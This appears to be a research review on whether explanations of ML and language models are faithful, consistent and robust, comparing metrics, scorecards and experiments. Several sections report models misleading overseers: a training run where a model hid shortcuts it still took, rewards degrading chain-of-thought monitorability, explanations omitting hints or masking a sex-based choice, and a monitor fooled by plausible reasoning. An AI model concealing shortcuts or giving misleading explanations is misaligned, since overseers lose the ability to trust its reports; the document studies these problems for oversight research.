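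Szeider proposes that a faithful self-report should stay the same when the wording changes and the task does not. But the model's internal state can change even when the task doesn't. A model computes each rating from all the text so far, and after a reset that text includes the tool's reassuring message and the model's choice to use it. The model's internal activity must therefore differ at least slightly, and the rating may correctly report that difference. Szeider recognizes this possibility and compares it to a placebo, since a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill and says so is reporting accurately.

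The experiment therefore shows that the ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task, but leaves open whether they are unfaithful. Researchers could investigate this by looking for internal activity that tracks the ratings on other tasks and checking whether it also shifts after the reset. If the ratings fell while that activity stayed the same, the case that the ratings are unfaithful would be much stronger.

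### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They tested 18 models on seven sets of two-way choices, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, or whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

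Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then saw a similar case and predicted how the first model would answer it. For most of the datasets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age. The predictors always saw the original question and answer, and they made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is:

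normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0 percent on the accident dilemmas to 42.8 percent on predicting diabetes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

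An explanation could help the predictors without revealing anything about the model that wrote it, for instance by just pointing out which features matter for heart disease. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced gains of 28.0 to 33.2 percent, depending on the family, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 percent for the models' own explanations. The substitutes therefore achieved about 88 to 95 percent of the original gain.

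The models' own explanations still did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from hidden reasoning, which a model can use when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which produce no hidden reasoning, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. This is evidence that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, although its explanations seem to include only a modest amount of it.

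Despite the average gain, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one accident dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. It chose the option that killed the men both times, so the pedestrians' sex explains both decisions, while the stated principle explains only the first.

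However, a faithful explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction. In the two-cue model, whose score is the larger of two cues, "the first cue was strong" is a faithful explanation of the "yes" at (1, 0.2). A predictor who relied on it would expect a "no" at (0.2, 1), but the model answers "yes" there too. The explanation "either cue is enough" would have led to the right prediction. Explanations that state a general rule therefore score better on this measure, and an accurate explanation of a single decision can score poorly when the model uses different evidence on a similar input.

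Unstable decisions also lower the score, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer. This maximum gain was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so random variation in the answers explains only part of the shortfall.

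### How training changes what models write

Training can make written reasoning less faithful without fixing the behaviour that the reasoning used to reveal. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

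Training a model for consistent explanations carries the same risk. One of Fang and colleagues' methods rewards a model when the labels of its reasoning steps match a reference sequence. A model could earn that reward by writing more uniform steps while an irrelevant detail still influenced its answers. Lower drift after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model's decisions have changed.

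Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody grades it. One known cause is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits that training instils in one may spread to the other. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, which is rewards that don't match what the developers want.

Training doesn't always reduce faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues measured their normalized gain at successive stages of Olmo 3's training and found signs that it rose in the later stages, after the open model had learned to predict text.

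AI companies often measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The two can differ, because a chain of thought that contains only true statements but omits most of the steps gives a monitor little evidence. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI researchers who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out intermediate steps. The reported causes included greater ability, design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing costs.

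An explanation that omits an influence isn't always unfaithful, though. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

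A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads a model's written reasoning. Exame describes a security simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, but the published results include neither an explanation for the difference nor the number of cases. In other experiments, a monitor that read the reasoning caught problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

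## Is a consistent explanation more likely to be faithful?

Many tests give an explainer a lower score when its explanation changes while the model's decision stays the same. This makes sense only if the model's reasoning also stayed the same, which the tests usually don't check.

### The assumption behind the tests

These tests assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the prediction assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. If this holds, an explainer that gives very different explanations for similar decisions on similar inputs must be unfaithful.

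The assumption is that, at nearby inputs, similar reasoning leads to similar decisions and similar decisions come from similar reasoning. The first claim holds for the score of the two-cue model, which is the larger of two cues. If the first cue sets the score at two nearby inputs, the scores are nearly equal, although a yes-or-no decision can still flip when the cue falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The same model is a counterexample to the second claim, because its score is 1 at both (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1) but is set by a different cue at each. The tests depend on the second claim.

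Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption fails for explanations of a model's internal steps, such as circuits, because two models can always compute the same score with different arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend either assumption and leave the question of validity to later work.

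Even if the prediction assumption were true, it would be more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of explanations can be enough to disprove faithfulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg note that a proof might require checking the entire input space. Even checking every input would not prove faithfulness, because an explainer can satisfy the assumption by looking only at the decision. For example, it could return "the first cue" for every yes and "the second cue" for every no. Its explanations would then match exactly when the decisions do, as the assumption requires.

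They also argue that one counterexample isn't enough reason to reject an explainer. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong about some inputs. They would prefer to grade how faithful an explainer is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. On that view, consistency could be useful if it made faithfulness more likely, even without guaranteeing it.

### The case for consistency

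If an explainer gives a different top feature each time it runs on the same model and input, a user has little reason to believe any one answer. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to interpretability in general. They argue that without robustness, several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can remain plausible, so requiring robustness should help uncover the faithful ones.

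Their example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron causes the model to write "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, but only the first reading suggests that the model infers gender from profession. Repeating the analysis on more data of the same kind would confirm both readings.

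Lee and colleagues accept that both readings are reproducible and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. To choose between the readings, a researcher has to find inputs where they predict different behaviour, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. The example therefore supports testing an interpretation's predictions, and so its faithfulness, more than checking its consistency.

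Schuster and Boge want a stricter kind of consistency, in which each explainer is robust by itself and agrees with other explainers that have the same goal. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where a result that several methods reach independently is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

Agreement between two explainers is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent than when they make the same errors. Suppose each names the most important of ten features correctly 60 percent of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature in 36 percent of cases and on the same wrong feature in about 2 percent, so when they agree, they are right 95 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 60 percent of the time when they agree,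 no more often than either one alone.

Explainers often share sources of error. For example, several of them multiply the gradient by the input, so they all give a black background no importance. Schuster and Boge recognize that every explainer may agree on a wrong explanation, so they also require each explainer to distinguish between different cases.

That requirement is weaker than it looks when it compares only inputs and decisions. An edge detector would nearly always pass without using the model, because it draws similar outlines for similar images and different outlines for different images. It would fail only in the unusual case that two similar images get different decisions, and Schuster and Boge allow a relaxed version that tolerates some exceptions. Their requirement for whole models is more useful because it requires different explanations for models that behave differently,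 which an edge detector can't provide.

Schuster and Boge's study is purely conceptual. The experiments they cite show that explainers often fail these requirements, but they leave open how closely meeting the requirements is associated with being correct.

### When the reasoning really changes

Zhou and colleagues argue the opposite, using a decision tree that can send two similar inputs down different branches. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 dollars. If so, it checks the applicant's debts; if not, it checks whether the applicant has a guarantor. One applicant earns 30,100 dollars and is approved because her debts are low. Another earns 29,900 and is approved because he has a guarantor. An explainer that gives "low debts" as the reason for both approvals is consistent but wrong about the second applicant.

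Consistency and faithfulness also conflict for any model that behaves erratically. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) points out that a correct explanation of an unstable model must be unstable too.

How much this matters depends on how often a model switches. If incomes ranged evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars, only 0.2 percent of pairs of applicants 200 dollars apart would fall on opposite sides of the root's threshold, so a faithful explainer would still have high average consistency on this tree. The example refutes the rule that every pair of similar inputs must get similar explanations, but it doesn't show that average consistency is useless. A large neural network could switch much more often.

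Zhou and colleagues add that explanations that change slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct. In the extreme case, an explanation that gives every feature zero importance is trivial to understand and completely wrong. Consistency may therefore make people trust an explainer more without making it more faithful.

### A perfect score for a constant explanation

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measures consistency with a simple formula:

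ERI = 1 ÷ (1 + drift)

Drift is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. An explanation that never changes scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as drift grows. There are five variants:

- ERI-S adds small noise to the input.
- ERI-R makes one feature redundant with another.
- ERI-M compares stages of training or retrained models.
- ERI-D compares average explanations on two slightly different sets of data.
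- ERI-T compares explanations at successive moments in a sequence.

The researchers tested whether a high score means an explanation is useful. They compared a real explainer, gradient times input, with three artificial ones. They measured usefulness by how well the features an explainer ranked highest predicted an outcome. The measure was R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

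| Explainer | Drift over time | ERI-T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Explanation based only on the label | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution for every input | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant explanation | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The constant explanation got a perfect consistency score but was useless for prediction. The researchers conclude that reliability, as they define it, is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they recommend combining ERI with a check that excludes trivial explanations.

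R² doesn't measure faithfulness, because features can predict an outcome even if the model ignores them. The constant explanation is unfaithful because it would stay the same whatever the model did.

The low score of 0.21 doesn't show that the gradient times the input was unfaithful either. For a model that always doubles its input, this explainer gives 2 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 3, although the model works the same way both times. A drift as large as 3.87 also suggests that the distance grows with the size of the importance scores. If so, dividing all of them by 10 would raise ERI-T from 0.21 to 0.72 without changing any feature's relative importance.

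The paper's main comparison of explainers is hard to interpret because it mixes different quantities. MCIR, an explainer the same researchers developed, has zero drift everywhere, but according to a note this is true by construction. For two other methods, the entries are normalized measures of statistical dependence instead of drift. One of SHAP's entries is −0.29, but an average distance can't be negative. On electricity data, random importance scores had a temporal drift of 0.006, compared with 0.875 for SHAP, so random scores would count as far more reliable under ERI-T.

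In a separate comparison, seven methods, including SHAP, integrated gradients and random scores, ranked in the same order on ERI-S in simulated data as on R² in electricity forecasting. Integrated gradients came first on both (0.99 and 0.72) and random scores came last (0.75 and 0.10). This suggests that more consistent methods can also be more useful when the comparison leaves out constant explanations. But the comparison covers only seven methods, takes the two scores from different data, and doesn't measure faithfulness.

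### Consistency can reflect the model

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) propose another index, which gives more weight to changes in the most important features. They prove that it equals 1 exactly when the explanation never changes, so a constant explanation would get a perfect score on this index too.

Their experiments also show how much consistency can vary even when the explainer, SHAP, calculates exact Shapley values instead of estimating them. They trained four kinds of tree-based model, which allow this exact calculation, on data about customers, borrowers and employees. When they added 3 percent noise to the numerical inputs, average consistency ranged from 0.70 to 0.97.

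The lowest score came from LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees, on data about employees leaving a company. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and its accuracy rose slightly when the researchers added synthetic examples of the rarer outcome to the training data. The Shapley values were exact in both cases, so the fall came from the model. The lower score doesn't mean the explanations described the model less accurately, although Văduva and colleagues treat such a fall as a loss of credibility.

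An explanation's consistency partly reflects how stable the model's output is. For random forests, output stability accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in consistency between cases, compared with 11 to 20 percent for the other three models. Some of this link is mathematical, because exact Shapley values must change whenever the output does.

Văduva and colleagues reply that a manager who receives inconsistent explanations will distrust the system, whatever causes the inconsistency. That is probably true, but the remedy depends on the cause. More samples can reduce an explainer's random error, but they can't fix inconsistency that comes from the model itself.

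*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It calls an explanation stable if the model's prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selects. The explanation "the first cue" fails this test at (0.2, 1), because the first cue alone gives a "no" and adding the second gives a "yes". A constant explanation can fail because the test involves running the model.

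### Optimizing for both properties

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let users choose how much faithfulness to give up for consistency. Without an optional term for smoothness across features, their method finds the explanation function E that minimizes:

λ_F ∫ ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² dx + λ_R ∬ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² s(x, x′) dx dx′

The first integral penalizes differences between the explanation and the model's gradient, ∇f(x), which is the standard of faithfulness here. The second penalizes differences between the explanations of two inputs, weighting each pair by s(x, x′), which is larger for inputs that the user considers more similar. The weights λ_F and λ_R set the balance between the two penalties.

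The two-cue model shows what this does. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.98) and (0, 1) at (0.98, 1). If we apply the formula to just these two inputs, count the pair once and set λ_F and s to 1, the best explanations are:

| λ_R | Explanation at (1, 0.98) | Explanation at (0.98, 1) | Faithfulness penalty | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
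| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.91 | 0.005 |

The penalties are the unweighted squared differences. As λ_R grows, both explanations approach (0.5, 0.5) and no longer show which cue set the score. Both penalties can be zero only if the explanation equals the gradient at every input and never changes, which requires a linear model.

Whether the compromise is less faithful depends on the size of the changes it is supposed to describe. At (1, 0.98), lowering the first cue by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.02. The gradient implies a fall of 0.1, and the compromise with λ_R at 1 implies 0.067, which is closer. Lowering the second cue by 0.1 doesn't change the score, which matches the gradient, but the compromise implies a fall of 0.033. Over these two changes, the compromise's total squared error is about half the gradient's.

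*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths an explainer's output by approximating the median of its attributions under random noise. This slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explainers on standard tests but significantly increased it on the paper's own "robust" versions of those tests.

Smoothing can also reduce faithfulness without improving consistency. Tadesse and colleagues found this when they applied SmoothGrad to a sum of cubes. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise of standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². More noise moves every explanation further from the gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. Their own method balanced faithfulness and consistency better in their tests, though partly because it directly minimizes the penalties that the tests measured.

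Another option is to change the model. Subhash and colleagues note that a gradient is completely faithful only where the model has no curvature, and that retraining a model on deliberately altered inputs can improve both faithfulness and consistency. This helps a developer who is still building a model, but explanations of the retrained model can't account for decisions the old one already made.

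The right balance between faithfulness and consistency also depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with consistent ones. A high consistency score is no longer much evidence of faithfulness once the explanation method has optimized for consistency.

### Comparing all inputs with the same label

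Some measures expect similar explanations for every input in a class, even when the inputs have little in common. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an Explanation Stability Score as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of two texts, taken over all pairs with the same sentiment label. The similarity is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

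If one positive film review praises the acting and another praises the music, faithful explanations should differ. In the two-cue model, the inputs (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) both get a "yes". Their exact Shapley attributions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), have a cosine similarity of only 0.22, whereas an explainer that always returned the first cue would score 1.

Zhou and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier for which SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 in one review. Of the words with a more positive meaning than "memorable", only 3.1 percent scored at least that high. This variation in scores among similar words could be correct, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

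Sakib and colleagues compared their score with faithfulness, which they define as the average drop in predicted probability after masking the five words with the largest SHAP scores. The table gives their results for three language models on short film reviews.

| Model | Explanation Stability Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.0025 |
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0199 |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0052 |

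Of the three models, RoBERTa had the most consistent explanations and the least faithful ones, and the same was true on a second set of reviews. But three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and masking scores from different models aren't directly comparable. The faithfulness results are also uncertain because Sakib and colleagues describe the measure as a fall in probability in one place and as a correlation in another. They also suspect a numerical problem with RoBERTa.

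Replacing some words with synonyms lowered BERT's stability score from 0.1097 to 0.0945. The lower score comes from comparing rewritten reviews with other rewritten reviews in the same class, so it doesn't show how much any one review's explanation changed after rewording. Measuring that change would be a better test of consistency.

### When consistency counts as evidence

Consistency is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations are more likely to be consistent than unfaithful ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

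new odds of faithfulness = old odds × P(consistent if faithful) ÷ P(consistent if unfaithful)

Suppose a tester initially thinks an explainer is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, then finds that its explanations are consistent. With invented probabilities, the result might be:

| What the tester knows | P(consistent if faithful) | P(consistent if unfaithful) | New probability of faithfulness |
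|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is unchanged and the explainer responds to the model | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The explainer responds to the model, but the mechanism may have changed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The mechanism is unchanged, but the explainer may ignore the model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Consistency is strong evidence of faithfulness only in the first row. Inconsistency there would be even stronger evidence against faithfulness, lowering its probability from 0.50 to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60), or about 0.08.

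The tester has to establish, without relying on the explanations, that the mechanism is unchanged. This is easy when only the explainer's random seed changes. It is also easy for a small decision tree, where the tester can check whether two inputs follow the same path. It is much harder for a neural network given two different inputs. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the mechanism is unchanged, and even circuits that work under both conditions can contain more than one mechanism.

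A tester can check that the explainer responds to the model by randomizing the model's weights and seeing whether the explanations change. A more demanding check uses cases where the model's reasoning is known to differ, such as (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) in the two-cue model. An explainer that gives the same explanation for both fails this check, however consistent it is elsewhere.

An explainer can pass consistency checks and still make the same error every time. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input hides any reliance on black pixels on every run. Consistency can rule out large random errors, but finding a systematic error requires testing the explanation against the model.

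## How can the three be measured together?

A tester who measures decision robustness, consistency and faithfulness on the same runs can often work out why an explanation changed. Existing frameworks tend to omit part of this. The "Credibility Index" that Văduva and colleagues propose depends on consistency alone. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a sanity check, such as randomizing the model's weights, plus at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. But a developer could complete it with tests on unrelated inputs, and would then learn little about how the properties combine.

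### The FDA researchers' scorecard

Lago and colleagues designed a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. One part describes the explainer, its intended users and its known limits. The other grades the explainer on consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness (whether the explanation helps a doctor do the task better or faster).

The researchers tested every criterion except usefulness on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The detector had been trained on lesions with a radius of 7 mm, so they used 5 mm lesions to make the task harder. They compared heatmaps from Eigen-CAM, which highlights the main pattern in the network's activity, and Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records how much each one affects the prediction. When the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, three measures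 of heatmap similarity fluctuated notably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps were more plausible and more faithful than Eigen-CAM's.

Lago and colleagues want testers to check consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and to involve doctors only if an explainer passes all three. Leaving the doctors until last saves their time. The order of the other checks is harder to defend, because a tester can run them on stored images. If a classifier uses different tissue at a lower dose, faithful heatmaps have to differ too, so they could fail the consistency check before anyone tests their fidelity. Rotation can cause the same problem. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a model may switch to a different part of a flipped or rotated image while predicting the same class, and that a faithful attribution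 should show the switch.

Checking plausibility before fidelity is also risky. A faithful heatmap of the classifier that relied on patient information in the image background would highlight that background and fail the plausibility check. The tester might then discard the explainer without discovering the classifier's flaw.

The scorecard sets no pass marks. Lago and colleagues say that each application must define and justify its own thresholds, and that some may prioritize consistency and others fidelity. A lenient consistency threshold would reject fewer faithful heatmaps. But a tester can't decide how much change to allow without knowing how much the model's use of the image changed, and the consistency check doesn't measure that.

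One of their fidelity examples also conflicts with the consistency criterion. For each of two heatmaps, they blanked the part of the image that the heatmap marked brightest, and the prediction stayed the same both times. They judged the heatmap that then changed a lot to be more faithful than the one that barely changed. Under the consistency criterion, a large change in a heatmap after a small change to the image counts against the explainer. The unchanged predictions also give little reason to think that the model needed either area. Software in the FDA's catalogue of regulatory science tools has separate modules for fidelity and consistency.

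### The Madagascar Trust Score

Ralinirina and colleagues combine consistency (R) and faithfulness (F) into a single Trust Score for their malnutrition models:

T = αR + βF, where α + β = 1

Both weights are 0.5 by default. To calculate F, the researchers replace the k features that the explainer ranks highest with their average values:

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| ÷ |f(x)|

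A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. F is the mean of Fₖ for k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82, out of 83 features.

According to the paper's text, an F near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The printed formula gives the opposite result, because when removing the features changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and Fₖ is 1. An explainer that always named the same features, none of which affected the prediction, would therefore score 1 for consistency, faithfulness and trust. This advantage would shrink at the highest values of k, where the test removes almost every feature.

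The published results seem to follow the printed formula, because they mostly fall as more features are removed. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave an F₃ of 0.984, meaning the output changed by only 1.6 percent on average. Removing SHAP's top three gave 0.839, a change of 16.1 percent. Ralinirina and colleagues take the 0.984 as a sign that LIME had found important features, and LIME's Trust Score is higher than SHAP's (0.81 against 0.73). Replacing F with 1 − F, which matches the text, gives SHAP the higher Trust Score (0.47 against 0.43).

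For XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, F was about 0.62 for both explainers, whether the test removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts the outputs by a roughly constant fraction, whichever features are removed. But they also write that extreme confidence should push F close to 1, which doesn't fit a value of 0.62.

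The flat scores could instead mean that XGBoost relied on very few features and both explainers ranked them in the top three. Removing those three would change the output by 38 percent, and removing more would add nothing. SHAP's all-zero explanations for some inputs count against this, since a list of tied zeros has no real top three. Removing three random features would help settle this. The explainers probably found the right features if F rose close to 1, but if it stayed at 0.62, the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

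Even with a corrected formula, an average would hide which property had failed. SHAP's Trust Score was 0.80 for XGBoost and 0.81 for a neural network trained with extra protection against overfitting. Its consistency was 0.98 and its F 0.62 for XGBoost, compared with 0.75 and 0.87 for the network. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average, one system can outscore another while doing worse on the property that matters most. With equal weights, for example, an explainer with perfect consistency and no faithfulness scores 0.50, beating one that scores 0.45 on both. The paper recommends using a combined score only to rank systems that have already met each essential requirement.

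Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance. They suggest a larger weight α when non-technical staff will read the explanations and a larger weight β when a regulator needs an accurate account of the model. But adjusting the weights doesn't show which property failed. The Trust Score also leaves out decision robustness, so it penalizes an explanation for changing even when the added noise has changed the decision.

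### Plotting changes in decisions against changes in explanations

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They added noise to parts of the image that didn't matter for the task, such as the background. To keep the quantities separate, they plotted how much the robot's action changed against how similar the heatmaps stayed.

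They compared three explainers. Their own method, ISS, blurs random parts of the image and records how much the action changes. The second uses the model's attention weights, and the third uses the token norm, the overall size of the numbers that represent each part of the image. In a separate experiment on 1,000 episodes, they altered textures or shapes in irrelevant areas, or pasted patches over those areas, and measured how closely changes in the heatmap tracked changes in the action.

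| Explainer | Change in action | Heatmap similarity | Correlation between changes in heatmap and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.002 | 0.959 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Token norm | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

The token norm gave the most consistent heatmaps, so a tester who measured only consistency would have chosen it, even though its heatmaps tracked the robot's actions worst.

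The correlation is weaker evidence of faithfulness. ISS builds its heatmaps from changes in the action, so a test based on those changes may favour it. A heatmap could also change at the right times while always highlighting the wrong place. In the two-cue model, a faithful explanation can change completely while the score stays the same, which would lower the correlation.

The first column of results is also puzzling because the change in action is higher for the token norm than for the other two explainers. An explainer doesn't alter the policy, so the figure should be identical for all three if they ran on the same episodes with the same noise. The difference suggests that the runs weren't identical.

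A more informative plot would show one point for each pair of runs instead of one average for each explainer. An average explanation change of 0.3 could mean that every explanation changed moderately or that 30 percent changed completely. Pairs where the explanation changed a lot but the decision barely changed should be investigated with transfer tests. If the decision changed and the explanation didn't, the explainer's output may not depend on the model.

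### Comparing only runs that give the same answer

When a language model's answer changes between runs, its reasoning usually should too. A measure that mixes those runs with same-answer runs can make stable reasoning look unstable. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, avoid this by measuring the two separately. They propose sampling 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, recording how far the answers agree, then comparing the reasoning only among solutions that reach the most common answer:

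reasoning stability = 1 − mean distance between pairs of solutions with the most common answer

To find the distance between two solutions, they split each into individual claims and line up the claims in order. A language model then estimates whether each claim implies its partner in the other solution. Two wordings of the same claim therefore count as similar, while contradictory claims count as different even if they share most of their words.

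Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one answer six times and another four times. The distance between the reasoning in two runs is 0.1 when their answers match and 0.7 when they differ. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 21 share an answer, so the mean distance is (21 × 0.1 + 24 × 0.7) ÷ 45 = 0.42. Stability, which is one minus this distance, is 0.58. Among the six runs with the most common answer, stability is 0.90. The overall score is lower because the model changed its answer, not because its reasoning for a given answer was unstable.

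Shukla and colleagues combine reasoning stability with measures of agreement between answers, the validity of each step, and whether the reasoning supports the answer. To test support, they edit one step, write down how the answer should change, and have a model from a different family than the one that wrote the reasoning answer from the edited version. The test can therefore show whether the written steps lead to the answer, but not whether the original model relied on them. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't assess a model's private computation.

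Shukla and colleagues combine the four measures in a weighted geometric mean, so if one is close to 0, the total is too. With an ordinary average, three measures at 0.9 and one at 0 would still produce about 0.68. The geometric mean suits properties that every good explanation must have, but reasoning stability is not such a property because, as they note, two different proofs can both be valid. If all four measures started at 0.9 and stability fell to 0.2 because the model alternated between two valid proofs, the total would fall from 90 to 62 out of 100 with equal weights. Their system also reports the four measures separately, so a user can see why the total fell. They have not yet published experimental results, so nobody knows how well the score detects bad reasoning.

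### A protocol for measuring all three

The following steps combine the useful parts of these frameworks with the controls from earlier experiments:

1. Fix the conditions, the explainer's settings and the faithfulness specification before seeing any results.
2. Rerun the explainer on unchanged inputs under each condition to find the noise floor.
3. Record decision agreement over all pairs of runs.
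4. Test each explanation's faithfulness under its own condition, and compare it with random features.
5. Compute consistency separately for pairs with the same decision and pairs with different decisions.
6. Run transfer tests, which apply each explanation under the other condition.
7. Put a constant explainer and a random explainer through the same tests.
8. Report all the values separately.

First, the tester should choose the altered inputs without checking how the model responds to them. Shanklin and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a faithfulness specification.

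The tester also has to decide how to match the parts of two explanations. Lago and colleagues turned the heatmap of a rotated image back to its original position before comparing it. Without a step like this, a harmless change to the input can look like a large shift in the explanation. Szandala and Raczkowski randomly relabelled the points of a graph, which changes nothing of substance. A measure that tracked connections by their labels still changed by 0.69 on simulated graphs and 0.83 on real ones. When they grouped connections by their role in the graph instead, the measure didn't change.

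*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows one way to measure the noise floor. It ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset and included a random explainer for comparison. The faithfulness test needs repeated runs too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined written descriptions of features inside language models and found that nearly identical descriptions could get very different scores. Much of the variation came from which text passages the test used. Explanations can therefore be consistent even when their faithfulness scores are unreliable.

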